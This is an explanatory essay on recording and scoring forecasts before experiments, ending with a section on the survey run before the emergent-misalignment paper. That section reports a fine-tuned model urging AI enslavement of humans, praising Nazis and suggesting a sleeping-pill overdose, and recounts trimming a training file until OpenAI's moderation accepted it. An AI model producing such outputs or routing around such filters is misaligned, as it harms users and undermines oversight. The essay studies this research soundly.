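# Recording researchers' predictions before language model behavior experiments

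## Why predictions are recorded before results, and how they are scored

Researchers record a prediction by writing down and dating what they expect an experiment to show before they know the result. Economists and psychologists began doing this seriously in the second half of the 2010s. Some researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since adopted the practice. Their results often surprise them, but readers often say they would have expected those results.

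Unless predictions are recorded before the results are known, nobody can check a later claim that the results were obvious. *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019) quotes the behavioral economist Stefano DellaVigna on a familiar seminar scene in which a speaker presents findings that took years to gather and someone in the audience calls out that everybody knew this already. DellaVigna suspected that in most such cases somebody would have said the same about the opposite finding.

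### What people remember having expected

Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, found this bias by comparing people's memories of their predictions with a written record. In 1972 they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint space program. Some time after the trips, they unexpectedly gave the same students the questionnaire again and asked them to repeat their original numbers, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

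About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Based on the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally given an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it had not. For events that had not happened, the bias was weak overall, and chance could explain it.

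The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect (a correlation of 0.17). Fischhoff's best-known experiment, from 1975, compared people who knew how a historical episode had ended with people who did not. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of it with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced the bias both in people's memory of their own estimates and in comparisons between informed and uninformed judgments. The bias also extends to the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of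 that finding with 608 participants and a moderate effect (0.40 standard deviations).

Even if hindsight bias is small, predictions are worth recording as long as some people misremember theirs and nobody, including those people, can tell who they are. Good intentions are a poor substitute for a record, since warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

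### What there is to predict

In a language model behavior experiment, the experimenter usually changes either the prompt (the text the model receives) or the model itself, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset). The experimenter then asks the model a fixed list of questions and samples many answers to each, since the answers can vary. A judge, often a second language model working from written criteria, sorts the answers. The experimenter then calculates the percentage that show the behavior of interest and compares it with the percentage for a model without the change.

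One such experiment fine-tunes a model to answer requests for a bird species with archaic bird names. Afterwards the model may talk as though it lived in the 19th century even on unrelated subjects, for example by saying that there are 38 US states. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a follow-up that dilutes the archaic names with harmless training examples, notes that the earlier work found a broad 19th-century persona in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in a model with openly available weights, and no significant effect in the small model Qwen3-8B. Whether the prediction "The model will start to sound Victorian" is correct therefore depends on the model, so a forecast has to name the model.

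A psychological theory of model behavior tries to predict experimental results from traits, personas, motives or self-descriptions it attributes to the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is a recent example. It starts from the base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. To continue novels, speeches and forum threads well, the base model has to learn to simulate many characters. According to the paper, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

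The theory predicts that fine-tuning a model to respond to an input x with an output y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably not an ethical professional, so a model that learns to do this should become worse in other ways too. That matches emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. If the user's request in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of bad character, so the theory correctly predicts that the broad harm disappears.

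This is a good fit, but Marks and colleagues published the theory in February 2026, when all these results were already known. They say the general idea is older, and some earlier proponent may well have expected the results. Still, the rule allows different forecasts. A person who uses archaic bird names might live in 1880 or might be a historian, and the rule gives no percentage for either. Marks and colleagues say it would count against the theory if assistants behaved in ways extremely unlike any human, fictional character or other persona, but they concede that it is often difficult to tell whether a given behavior qualifies. Testing whether the theory helps with prediction as well as explanation requires forecasts that its users made before the result was known.

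### Three kinds of record

An elicited forecast is a prediction of an experiment's outcome that someone requests and records before the forecaster knows the result. These forecasts usually come from surveys. A survey shows what a particular group believed given the information in the questionnaire, so readers can tell whether a finding departed from expert opinion or confirmed it. It doesn't show what people who did not answer believed, or whether respondents thought hard. The question itself may also hint at the result, since researchers seldom ask about experiments in which they expect nothing to happen.

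In preregistration, an experimenter publishes a dated, unchangeable statement of her hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data. Its main use is to separate confirmatory analysis, which the experimenter named in advance as the test of a hypothesis, from exploration, in which a researcher looks through the data for patterns and can nearly always find one. The teaching page *Obvious Theories* similarly argues that the sure way for researchers to avoid hindsight is to formulate the theory before collecting the data. However, a registered hypothesis is only weak evidence that the experimenter believes it. She may register a hypothesis that she thinks has a 30% chance of being true because it is worth testing, and most registrations give no probability. Registration also does not show that anyone else would have doubted the hypothesis.

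Published forecasts are predictions that people make publicly, under their own name or a pseudonym, in an essay, a forum comment or an entry on a forecasting platform. They can prove that a particular person foresaw a particular result, as the person in DellaVigna's audience claims to have done. But people choose what to predict, and readers pass on the predictions that come true, so others may hear about one striking success and not the thirty misses. A published forecast is therefore evidence of a person's skill only if someone counts all the forecasts that person made.

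These records also differ in when they must be made. Experimenters must preregister before they see the data, and preferably before they run the experiment. An elicited forecast can be collected later, as long as the respondent has not seen the result. Researchers can therefore finish an experiment and withhold the results for a few weeks while they survey their colleagues, as happened in 2025 with emergent misalignment. By then they know which outcomes to ask about, and can list the real result among decoy results, which are invented but plausible, so that respondents cannot tell which one occurred.

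A second kind of selection arises when a team decides to run a survey only after seeing something odd. The team then collects forecasts only for odd results, which makes experts look worse at prediction than they are. Collecting forecasts for every planned experiment avoids this. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that DellaVigna and two colleagues launched in 2019, took this approach. Forecasters reviewed proposed studies, and the researchers were to receive the forecasts only after gathering their data.

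A recorded prediction is worthless if people can argue afterward about whether it came true. "The model will become misaligned" has this problem because readers can disagree about what counts as misaligned. It would be better to predict that "the judge will mark more than 10% of answers to these eight questions as harmful", which can be checked by counting the marked answers. Even professionals find it hard to write questions with clear outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports that Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

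### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that measures how good a forecast was, given the outcome. The two most common rules for yes-or-no questions are Brier loss and log loss. Brier loss is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability that the event will happen and the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both.

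| Stated probability | Brier loss, event happens | Brier loss, event does not happen | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Suppose two forecasters predict whether the fine-tuned model will pass that 10% mark, and it does. If one gave it a 20% chance and the other 60%, their penalties are 0.64 and 0.16 under the Brier rule, and 1.61 and 0.51 under log loss.

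The squaring looks arbitrary, but it keeps forecasters honest. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Let q be what the forecaster really believes and p what she says. Her expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

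The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so her best policy is to report the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and the outcome lacks this property because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% and says 60% has an expected loss of 0.48, but if she says 100%, it falls to 0.40. Under the Brier rule, the same exaggeration would raise her expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, lists a linear score of this kind among the improper rules still in common use.

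Marking forecasts simply right or wrong has a different defect. The score depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls on, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. With a 50% threshold, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

Brier and log loss differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier losses are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their log losses are 4.61 and 6.91. A forecaster who gave it 0% has an infinite log loss, and her average stays infinite however well she predicts later. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe how an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention avoided this by truncating the log score at −10, which meant it was no longer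 proper. Brier loss is the safer choice for a survey of researchers, because some of them will enter 0%.

### Scoring a range

Many results of behavior experiments are percentages, which a forecaster can predict by giving a range. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result, with a 10% chance that the result falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. Bracher and colleagues give the standard score, which is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the result misses it. Here α is the probability of a result outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so the multiplier is 10.

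Suppose two forecasters predict what percentage of a fine-tuned model's answers will be harmful. One gives the interval 0 to 5%, the other 0 to 30%. Each score is the interval's width in percentage points plus 10 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. If the result is 20%, the narrow interval misses by 15 points and scores 5 + 10 × 15 = 155, while the wide one contains the result and scores 30. If the result is 4%, the narrow interval scores 5 and the wide one still scores 30, because width is penalized even when the interval contains the result. The narrow forecast scores better for any result below 7.5%.

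Analysts should choose among proper scoring rules before the results are in, because the choice can decide which forecaster scores best. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centered on 60 and widely spread, the other centered on 80 and narrower. When the count turns out to be 190, the first forecast gets the better log score, because its wide spread leaves slightly more probability that far out. The second does better on a score that combines several intervals, because its range lies closer to 190. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

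### Calibration and baseline forecasts

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a forecaster who gave 20% to something that then happened may have been right to do so. With many forecasts, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

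Bosse and colleagues note that it takes outcomes from many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one, because each question shows only whether the event occurred. As a rough calculation, suppose the true chance is 70% on every question. A forecaster who says 70% will then have a better Brier score than one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question, but the difference on any single question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. An experiment with a dozen measured outcomes can reveal very poor forecasting, but can hardly detect a small difference in skill.

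Calibration also isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency as the answer to every question is perfectly calibrated but says nothing about the case at hand. Waghmare and Ziegel describe an average score as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination (telling likely events from unlikely ones), plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. Only the first two reflect on the forecaster, so it makes sense to compare people on the same questions.

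Scoring predictions also requires a baseline forecast, the prediction of a simple rule that an expert or theory must beat to show value. Bosse and colleagues tested AI forecasters on 1,499 questions about world events and report average Brier losses of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 29% of the questions resolved as yes. Predicting 29% for every question would have given a loss of about 0.207, so the best model's loss was roughly a third lower than the baseline's and the weakest model's was about an eighth lower.

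For behavior experiments, the natural baseline is a prediction of "no effect", meaning that the fine-tuned model will answer much as it did before. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. If three of ten fine-tuning experiments produce broad changes in behavior, a theorist who expects such changes everywhere and gives each experiment a 60% chance has an average Brier loss of 0.30. A skeptic who gives each a 5% chance does slightly better, at 0.27, despite getting all three changes badly wrong. A forecaster who can tell which experiments will work, and gives those three 60% and the other seven 20%, has a loss of only 0.08. Someone who remembers only the hits would rate this forecaster and the theorist equally, because both gave those three experiments a 60% chance.

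### Why a rating of surprise is not enough

Researchers sometimes ask colleagues to rate how surprising they find a result, for instance from 1 to 5. These ratings can't be scored for accuracy because there is no outcome to compare them with, and two people who are equally surprised may give different ratings. The ratings also leave out what each person expected. Someone surprised that 20% of answers were harmful might have expected none, or 80%.

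Hindsight bias can also affect ratings of surprise that people give after they know the result. Fischhoff and Beyth found that the probabilities their students remembered giving implied few big surprises, while those on the original questionnaires implied more. A recorded probability makes the rating unnecessary because surprise can be calculated from it as the log loss, which is higher when the forecaster gave the actual outcome a lower probability.

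## What social scientists learned from collecting forecasts, 2016 to 2025

Economists and psychologists have collected enough forecasts of experiments to show that experts usually expect treatments to work better than they do. Predicting "no effect" is often more accurate than an individual expert's forecast, but the average of many experts' forecasts still helps predict what a treatment will do.

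### Predicting effort and betting on replications

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment on motivation. Online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn, and scored a point for each pair of presses. The 18 conditions gave them different reasons to keep going, such as piece-rate pay, delayed pay, a donation to the Red Cross or a comparison with other workers. The forecasters saw the results of three conditions (no pay, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points) and predicted the average score in each of the other 15.

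Across those 15 treatments, the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. DellaVigna and Pope found that 96% of individual experts were less accurate than the average forecast. People err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel when their forecasts are averaged. *SSC Journal Club*, a Slate Star Codex post about the paper, reports that a professor's forecast missed by 169 points on average and an undergraduate's by 187, but the average of five undergraduates' forecasts missed by only 115.

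In the published version of their paper (2018), DellaVigna and Pope report that citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not predict accuracy. Experts came closer than non-experts to the actual scores but were no better at ranking the treatments.

Meanwhile, other researchers asked their colleagues to bet on replications, which are repeats of published experiments with new participants. In these prediction markets, traders received tokens and used them to trade contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it did not. A price of 0.70 tokens therefore implied roughly a 70% chance of replication. Before the market opened, the traders also gave their own probabilities in a survey.

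*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. The survey averages were right 66% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63 and the average survey answer was 0.61, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets' predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while about a third of those priced higher failed.

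Predicting replication from the original p-value alone would have been as accurate as the markets. Gordon and colleagues split the findings by their original p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. These rates imply that predicting replication for the first group and failure for the second would also have been right about 73% of the time.

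### The 2019 proposal

Otis, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that researchers met after a 2018 conference on research transparency to discuss an online platform for collecting forecasts. In 2019 DellaVigna, Pope and Eva Vivalt argued for such a platform in *Science* and opened a trial version of the Social Science Prediction Platform. They gave three main reasons for collecting forecasts.

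The first was to identify which results really are surprising, by comparing them with what people expected beforehand. For instance, in a trial of incentives for health workers in Sierra Leone, the most successful incentive was not the one that most forecasters on the platform had expected to do best. David McKenzie and Edward Miguel describe this case and several others in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*

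The second reason for collecting forecasts was to make null results more informative. Journals seldom publish a finding that a program had no effect, but readers learn something from it if experts were confident that the program would work. McKenzie and co-authors tested three ways to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia and showed that the effects were smaller than experts had predicted.

Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, turn this comparison into a statistical test by using the average forecast, instead of zero, as the null hypothesis. Suppose experts expect a program to raise employment by 5 percentage points, and the trial estimates 0.5 points with a standard error of 1. The estimate is half a standard error from zero, so it does not differ significantly from zero. But it is 4.5 standard errors from the forecast, which is strong evidence that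 the experts were wrong. In 104 forecasting papers, Evans and colleagues found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

The third reason was to improve experimental design. Researchers can use forecasts to find questions on which experts disagree, or to drop treatments that nobody expects to work. This purpose conflicts somewhat with the platform's original plan, which Counts describes, to withhold forecasts until the data were in. A team that wants to change its design needs the forecasts earlier, and has to collect new ones if it changes the treatment.

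### How a study passes through the platform

To collect forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers first write a short survey. *Announcing the launch of the Social Science Prediction Platform*, by BITSS, the Berkeley research-transparency group that helped build the platform, offers a template and lists effect sizes and standard errors among the things they can ask about. They can send the survey to people they choose, open it to the public, or both. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors whose designs it has accepted in advance to submit their studies to the platform before outcome data are available.

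A forecaster first sees a page describing the study. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) asked people on the platform to predict the results of a study of the platform's own forecasters. Their page gave the title, the authors, the field, an estimated completion time of ten minutes and a closing date of August 8, 2025. A short abstract described their data and said that the questions would concern average forecasts and accuracy. Forecasters who logged in could later compare their answers with the results.

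Forecasters answer the survey with numbers, either by typing them or by moving a slider. If the outcome is a vaccination rate, they might enter the increase they expect in percentage points. Researchers can also ask for effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people, which lets them compare studies that measure different things.

In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected forecasts for three studies and randomly varied the format. They compared raw units with standard deviations, typed answers with sliders, small reference values with large ones, and narrow sliders with wide ones. Most of these variations made little difference, but wider sliders produced higher forecasts, perhaps because forecasters assumed that any value on the slider was a reasonable answer.

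Anyone can sign up to make forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which also relies on a paid panel. The platform's *Newsletters* describe an early panel of more than 90 academic researchers, when each survey drew over 60 forecasts. In early 2025, McKenzie and Miguel reported a median of 79 forecasts per completed project. Surveys usually stay open for weeks or months.

Some surveys also pay for accuracy. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) offered a fixed payment for forecasts within set bounds of the result, and a 5% lottery decided who could receive it. This is simple to explain, but it doesn't reward forecasters for reporting the average effect they expect. Someone who sees a 70% chance of no effect and a 30% chance of a 10-point effect expects 3 points on average, but is more likely to be paid for answering zero. The payment therefore has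 to reward the answer that the question asks for, for the same reason that a scoring rule should be proper.

Once researchers have their results, they can plot the average forecast next to each estimated effect. Miguel and co-authors did this for a trial of housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan. Some of the main effects were zero or negative, and most were smaller than researchers and policy experts had predicted. By 2026 the Social Science Prediction Platform listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

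### What the first 100 projects showed

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects, which accounted for about 34,000 of the forecasts.

On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects (the differences treatments made compared with a control group). But the average forecast for a treatment was still quite predictive of its actual effect. According to the platform's own summary, combining even a few forecasts can meaningfully improve a study's design.

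Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. A person's record was a better guide to accuracy, because those who did well on one study tended to do well on others. DellaVigna and Vivalt could therefore identify "superforecasters" whose predictions were consistently good. The platform's panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other respondents, but repeat forecasters in general were not.

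DellaVigna and Vivalt use these findings to build better forecasts. They give more weight to people with a record of accuracy, and shrink the combined forecast to correct for optimism. In its simplest form, shrinking means replacing the average forecast f with

b + w(f − b),

where b is a realistic benchmark, such as the usual effect of similar treatments, and w is a number between 0 and 1. If experts predict a 5-point effect, similar treatments usually achieve 1 point and w is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 3 points. The value of w should depend on how closely past forecasts tracked results.

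This correction matters when researchers decide how many participants to recruit, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If a team recruits enough people for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect, but the true effect is half that size, the team has only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

### Experts against simple rules

The optimism that DellaVigna and Vivalt report can be large enough to make a forecast of an effect's size less accurate than predicting no effect. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalyzed five studies in which 640 behavioral scientists had predicted experimental results. He compared their predictions with those of simple rules, which the original researchers had not done. Three of the studies tested nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such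 as a reminder text. For these, his rule was that no nudge would have any effect.

| What the scientists predicted | Forecasters | Simple rule | Scientists' loss | Rule's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weekly gym visits from 53 nudges | 90 practitioners | No effect | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 text-message treatments | 24 professors and graduate students | No effect | 64.24 | 4.80 |
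| Percentage-point effects of 14 nudge trials, randomly selected from 126 | 237 behavioral scientists | No effect | 54.59 | 7.48 |
| Points scored in DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing task | 213 economists | Interpolate from the three known results | 49,884 | 49,865 |
| Whether 44 psychology findings would replicate | 76 psychologists | 50% for every finding | 0.31 | 0.25 |

*The loss is the average squared error in the first four rows and the average Brier loss in the last. Lower is better.*

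The scientists' predictions were least accurate in the gym study. They expected the average nudge to produce 2.5 extra visits a week, but it produced about one every six weeks. They also expected text messages to produce 4.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people, but the messages produced 2.1. They expected nudge trials to raise the target behavior by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.61.

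The economists who predicted the key-pressing task did about as well as the simple rule, under which workers respond only to the money they expect to earn for themselves and not to any of the psychological effects the experiment was designed to measure. A second version, under which people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves, had a lower loss of 34,639, though chance could explain its advantage over the economists.

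Bowen suggests several reasons for the optimism. Behavioral scientists mostly read published studies, and journals prefer large, significant effects. He cites an estimate that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges sixfold. A survey also draws attention to the treatment and away from the other things that affect whether people go to the gym. Experience may help a little. In the nudge trials, scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points. This was about 1.4 points less than those who had run none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

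Warning forecasters may not correct their over-optimism. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, they remained too optimistic even after learning that a pilot of the same intervention had found no effect.

### Why the average can be informative and still lose to "no effect"

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasts predict effects, and Bowen found that they are less accurate than predicting "no effect". Both findings can hold, partly because a correlation ignores whether forecasts are too large overall. If a forecaster predicts k times the true effect for every treatment, her forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the results. When the true effect is e, her error is (k − 1)e, while the error of "no effect" is e. So if k is more than 2, she is less accurate than "no effect" on every treatment.

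The scientists in Bowen's three nudge studies were past that point on average. They overestimated the effects of text messages by a factor of about 2.1, nudge trials by about 3.1, and the gym nudges by about 15.

Another difference is that Bowen scored individuals, whereas the 0.77 correlation is for an average of 208 people. For squared error, the two are related exactly:

average loss of individuals = loss of the average forecast + variance of individual forecasts around it.

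Averaging removes the last term, which can be large, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. The average forecast's loss is therefore at least the square of the average overestimate. In the nudge trials, the scientists overestimated by 3.37 percentage points on average, so their average forecast would have had a loss of at least 11.4, compared with 7.48 for "no effect". The same calculation gives at least 5.8 against 4.80 for the flu messages, and at least 5.4 against 0.03 for the gym nudges. These figures are rough, particularly for the flu study, where the estimates are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that averaging alone would not have made the experts' forecasts better than "no effect" in any of the three, and that the experts also needed to shrink their forecasts.

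The key-pressing task was easier to forecast because forecasters saw three results in advance and so knew roughly how many points to expect. Individual economists matched the basic interpolation rule, and the average forecast beat nearly all of them. The average therefore probably beats that rule too, though it may not beat the Red Cross version.

The choice of baseline also matters. Predicting "no effect" is very hard to beat for gym nudges because their effects are close to zero, but it doesn't help a gym choose among 53 of them. Vivalt (2026) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI models beat this baseline when predicting the results of economics trials.

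One simple rule for predicting replications is to assume that all published psychology is false, which implies a 2.5% chance of success for each finding. Bowen found that individual psychologists had about the same Brier loss as this rule, and a higher loss than someone who answered 50% every time. In Gordon and colleagues' data, prediction markets on 40 of the same findings predicted 70% of the outcomes correctly. But the markets combined many people's information, and the share of correct predictions doesn't measure overconfidence. An outsider couldn't judge from either result alone how much the psychologists knew.

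Experts can also get the ranking of treatments wrong, not just the sizes of their effects. Evans and colleagues checked how often forecasts identify the better of two policies, and found that only some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing. They also describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were right about the fullest wallets, but they did not predict that people would return wallets more often when there was more money inside.

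### Lessons for other experiments

Several of these lessons apply even to a single experiment, including one on a language model. The easiest improvement is to ask several people and average their answers, since the average forecast of five undergraduates was more accurate than a typical professor's. Seniority and confidence are poor reasons to choose a forecaster. The experimenter should also record the "no effect" forecast alongside the human ones, and check that the answer format doesn't lead people to predict a large effect.

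Forecasters also need to know the scale of the outcome, so it helps to tell them the control group's result or ask them to predict it separately. In The Gambia, irregular migration had fallen sharply by the time the program ran, but local experts still thought it was much higher. Someone with that belief could judge a program correctly and still overestimate how much migration it prevents. Likewise, a person predicting how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers should know how often the original model does.

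Researchers should publish their forecasting survey because they have a stake in its results. Evans and colleagues list the strategic incentives of those who commission forecasts among the method's problems. A team that wants its finding to look surprising could describe the experiment vaguely or survey people who know little about it. Readers can check for this only if they can see the questions and who answered them.

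Other lessons depend on having many comparable treatments. DellaVigna and Pope could calculate a correlation between forecasts and results because all 15 treatments used the same task and the same points. Even with 15 treatments, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.92. With two treatments, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless the forecasts or the results are tied.

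Shrinking forecasts and finding superforecasters require an even longer record. DellaVigna and Vivalt could estimate how much to discount optimism because they had results from 66 projects, many of them tests of programs meant to help people. There is no reason to expect the same discount to work for predictions about fine-tuned models, where forecasters may well underestimate how far a change will spread. A researcher running the first experiment of a new kind can compare the forecasts with the result, but has no past errors to use in correcting them.

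## The survey taken before the emergent misalignment result was published, February 2025

In February 2025 a team that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that training a language model to write insecure code had made it malicious in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Before releasing the paper, they asked other researchers how surprising they would find such results. When readers said the finding was obvious, the team could point to people who had not expected it. But the survey collected ratings of surprise instead of probabilities, and Evans has described it only briefly.

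### What the model did

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention the hole. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper, describes the user as something of a novice who might actually run the code, which makes the assistant's behavior malicious.

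Afterwards the team asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Many answers were as friendly as before. In others the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, or suggested that a bored user take a large number of sleeping pills. When the podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed Evans in June 2025, he said such answers made up 20% of responses to the questions that showed the effect best and 6% on a wider set that the team had preregistered.

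The team also trained comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered. Models showed almost no misalignment after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance, for a computer security class. But training on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, did make a model misaligned, at least when the questions were formatted like the training data.

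The team also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, which it had trained to go along with harmful requests. Unlike the jailbroken model, the insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. In later tests, the effect also appeared in base models, and it was more frequent in the stronger GPT-4.1.

### An accidental discovery

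No theory led the team to look for emergent misalignment. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley explains that they were studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. They had planned to train a model to write insecure code and ask it whether it did so, but the experiment failed because OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file.

Betley tried again, removing examples that looked suspicious, having GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest would seem to a layperson, and searching for the largest file that OpenAI would accept. He asked the resulting model how aligned it was with human values, and its rating was much lower than the original model's rating of itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after a few attempts got a clearly misaligned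 answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky to find the effect. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, it is so weak that they would probably have missed it. Even with the full dataset, the final version of the "three thoughts" question draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early version had the same rate, ten attempts would have had only a 40% chance of producing at least one such answer.

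The effect was easy to miss, so the lack of earlier reports is weak evidence of what people expected. A researcher who did expect it might have tried a weaker model or a smaller dataset and found almost nothing.

The team doesn't seem to have written down a forecast of its own. Betley remembers being surprised that the model described itself as poorly aligned, and Evans told Filan that he was skeptical at first and suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model. Both gave these accounts after they knew the outcome. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were, but authors also benefit when their finding looks surprising.

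### What is known about the survey

Evans described the survey in the social media thread that announced the paper. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results and rated how surprising each one would be. The list included the team's real results among other plausible ones, and respondents did not know what the team had found. They rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

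The survey's list included the real results, so the team must have had them before writing it. That means they ran the survey after the experiments and before the release, too late to count as a preregistration. It is easy to confuse the survey with the part of the project that was preregistered, the wider set of questions put to the models.

Evans and others have described the survey without giving the number of respondents, the rating scale, the wording of the items or the ratings. Readers know that the respondents were surprised, but not how surprised they were or how they rated the decoys. The survey's value as evidence therefore depends largely on its design.

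### What the decoys prevent

Without decoys, asking about a result can be strong evidence that it happened. Suppose that, before being asked, a researcher would give a 2% chance that a model trained on insecure code will praise Hitler. She also believes that colleagues are ten times as likely to ask about such a result if it has happened. By Bayes' rule, hearing the question should raise her estimate to about 17%, and she may then report less surprise than she would have felt beforehand. If the survey includes decoys, and she thinks a false result is as likely to appear on the list as a real one, her estimate stays at 2%.

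For the survey to work, the decoys have to resemble the real results. If the real items mention Hitler and the enslavement of humanity while the decoys say things like "the model writes shorter answers", respondents could guess which is which from the style, or rate the real items as more surprising because they are more extreme. A fair decoy would be as dramatic and specific as the real items, such as "the model claims to be a human programmer held captive" or "the model insists that all software should be illegal".

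The team could also have based decoys on results that informed people expected. One commenter wrote after the release that he would have predicted a general loss of ability and, in programming, some habits of a malicious hacker, such as offering to break into things when asked to analyze server code. If respondents had rated that outcome much less surprising than praise of Hitler, the survey would have shown which result they expected instead.

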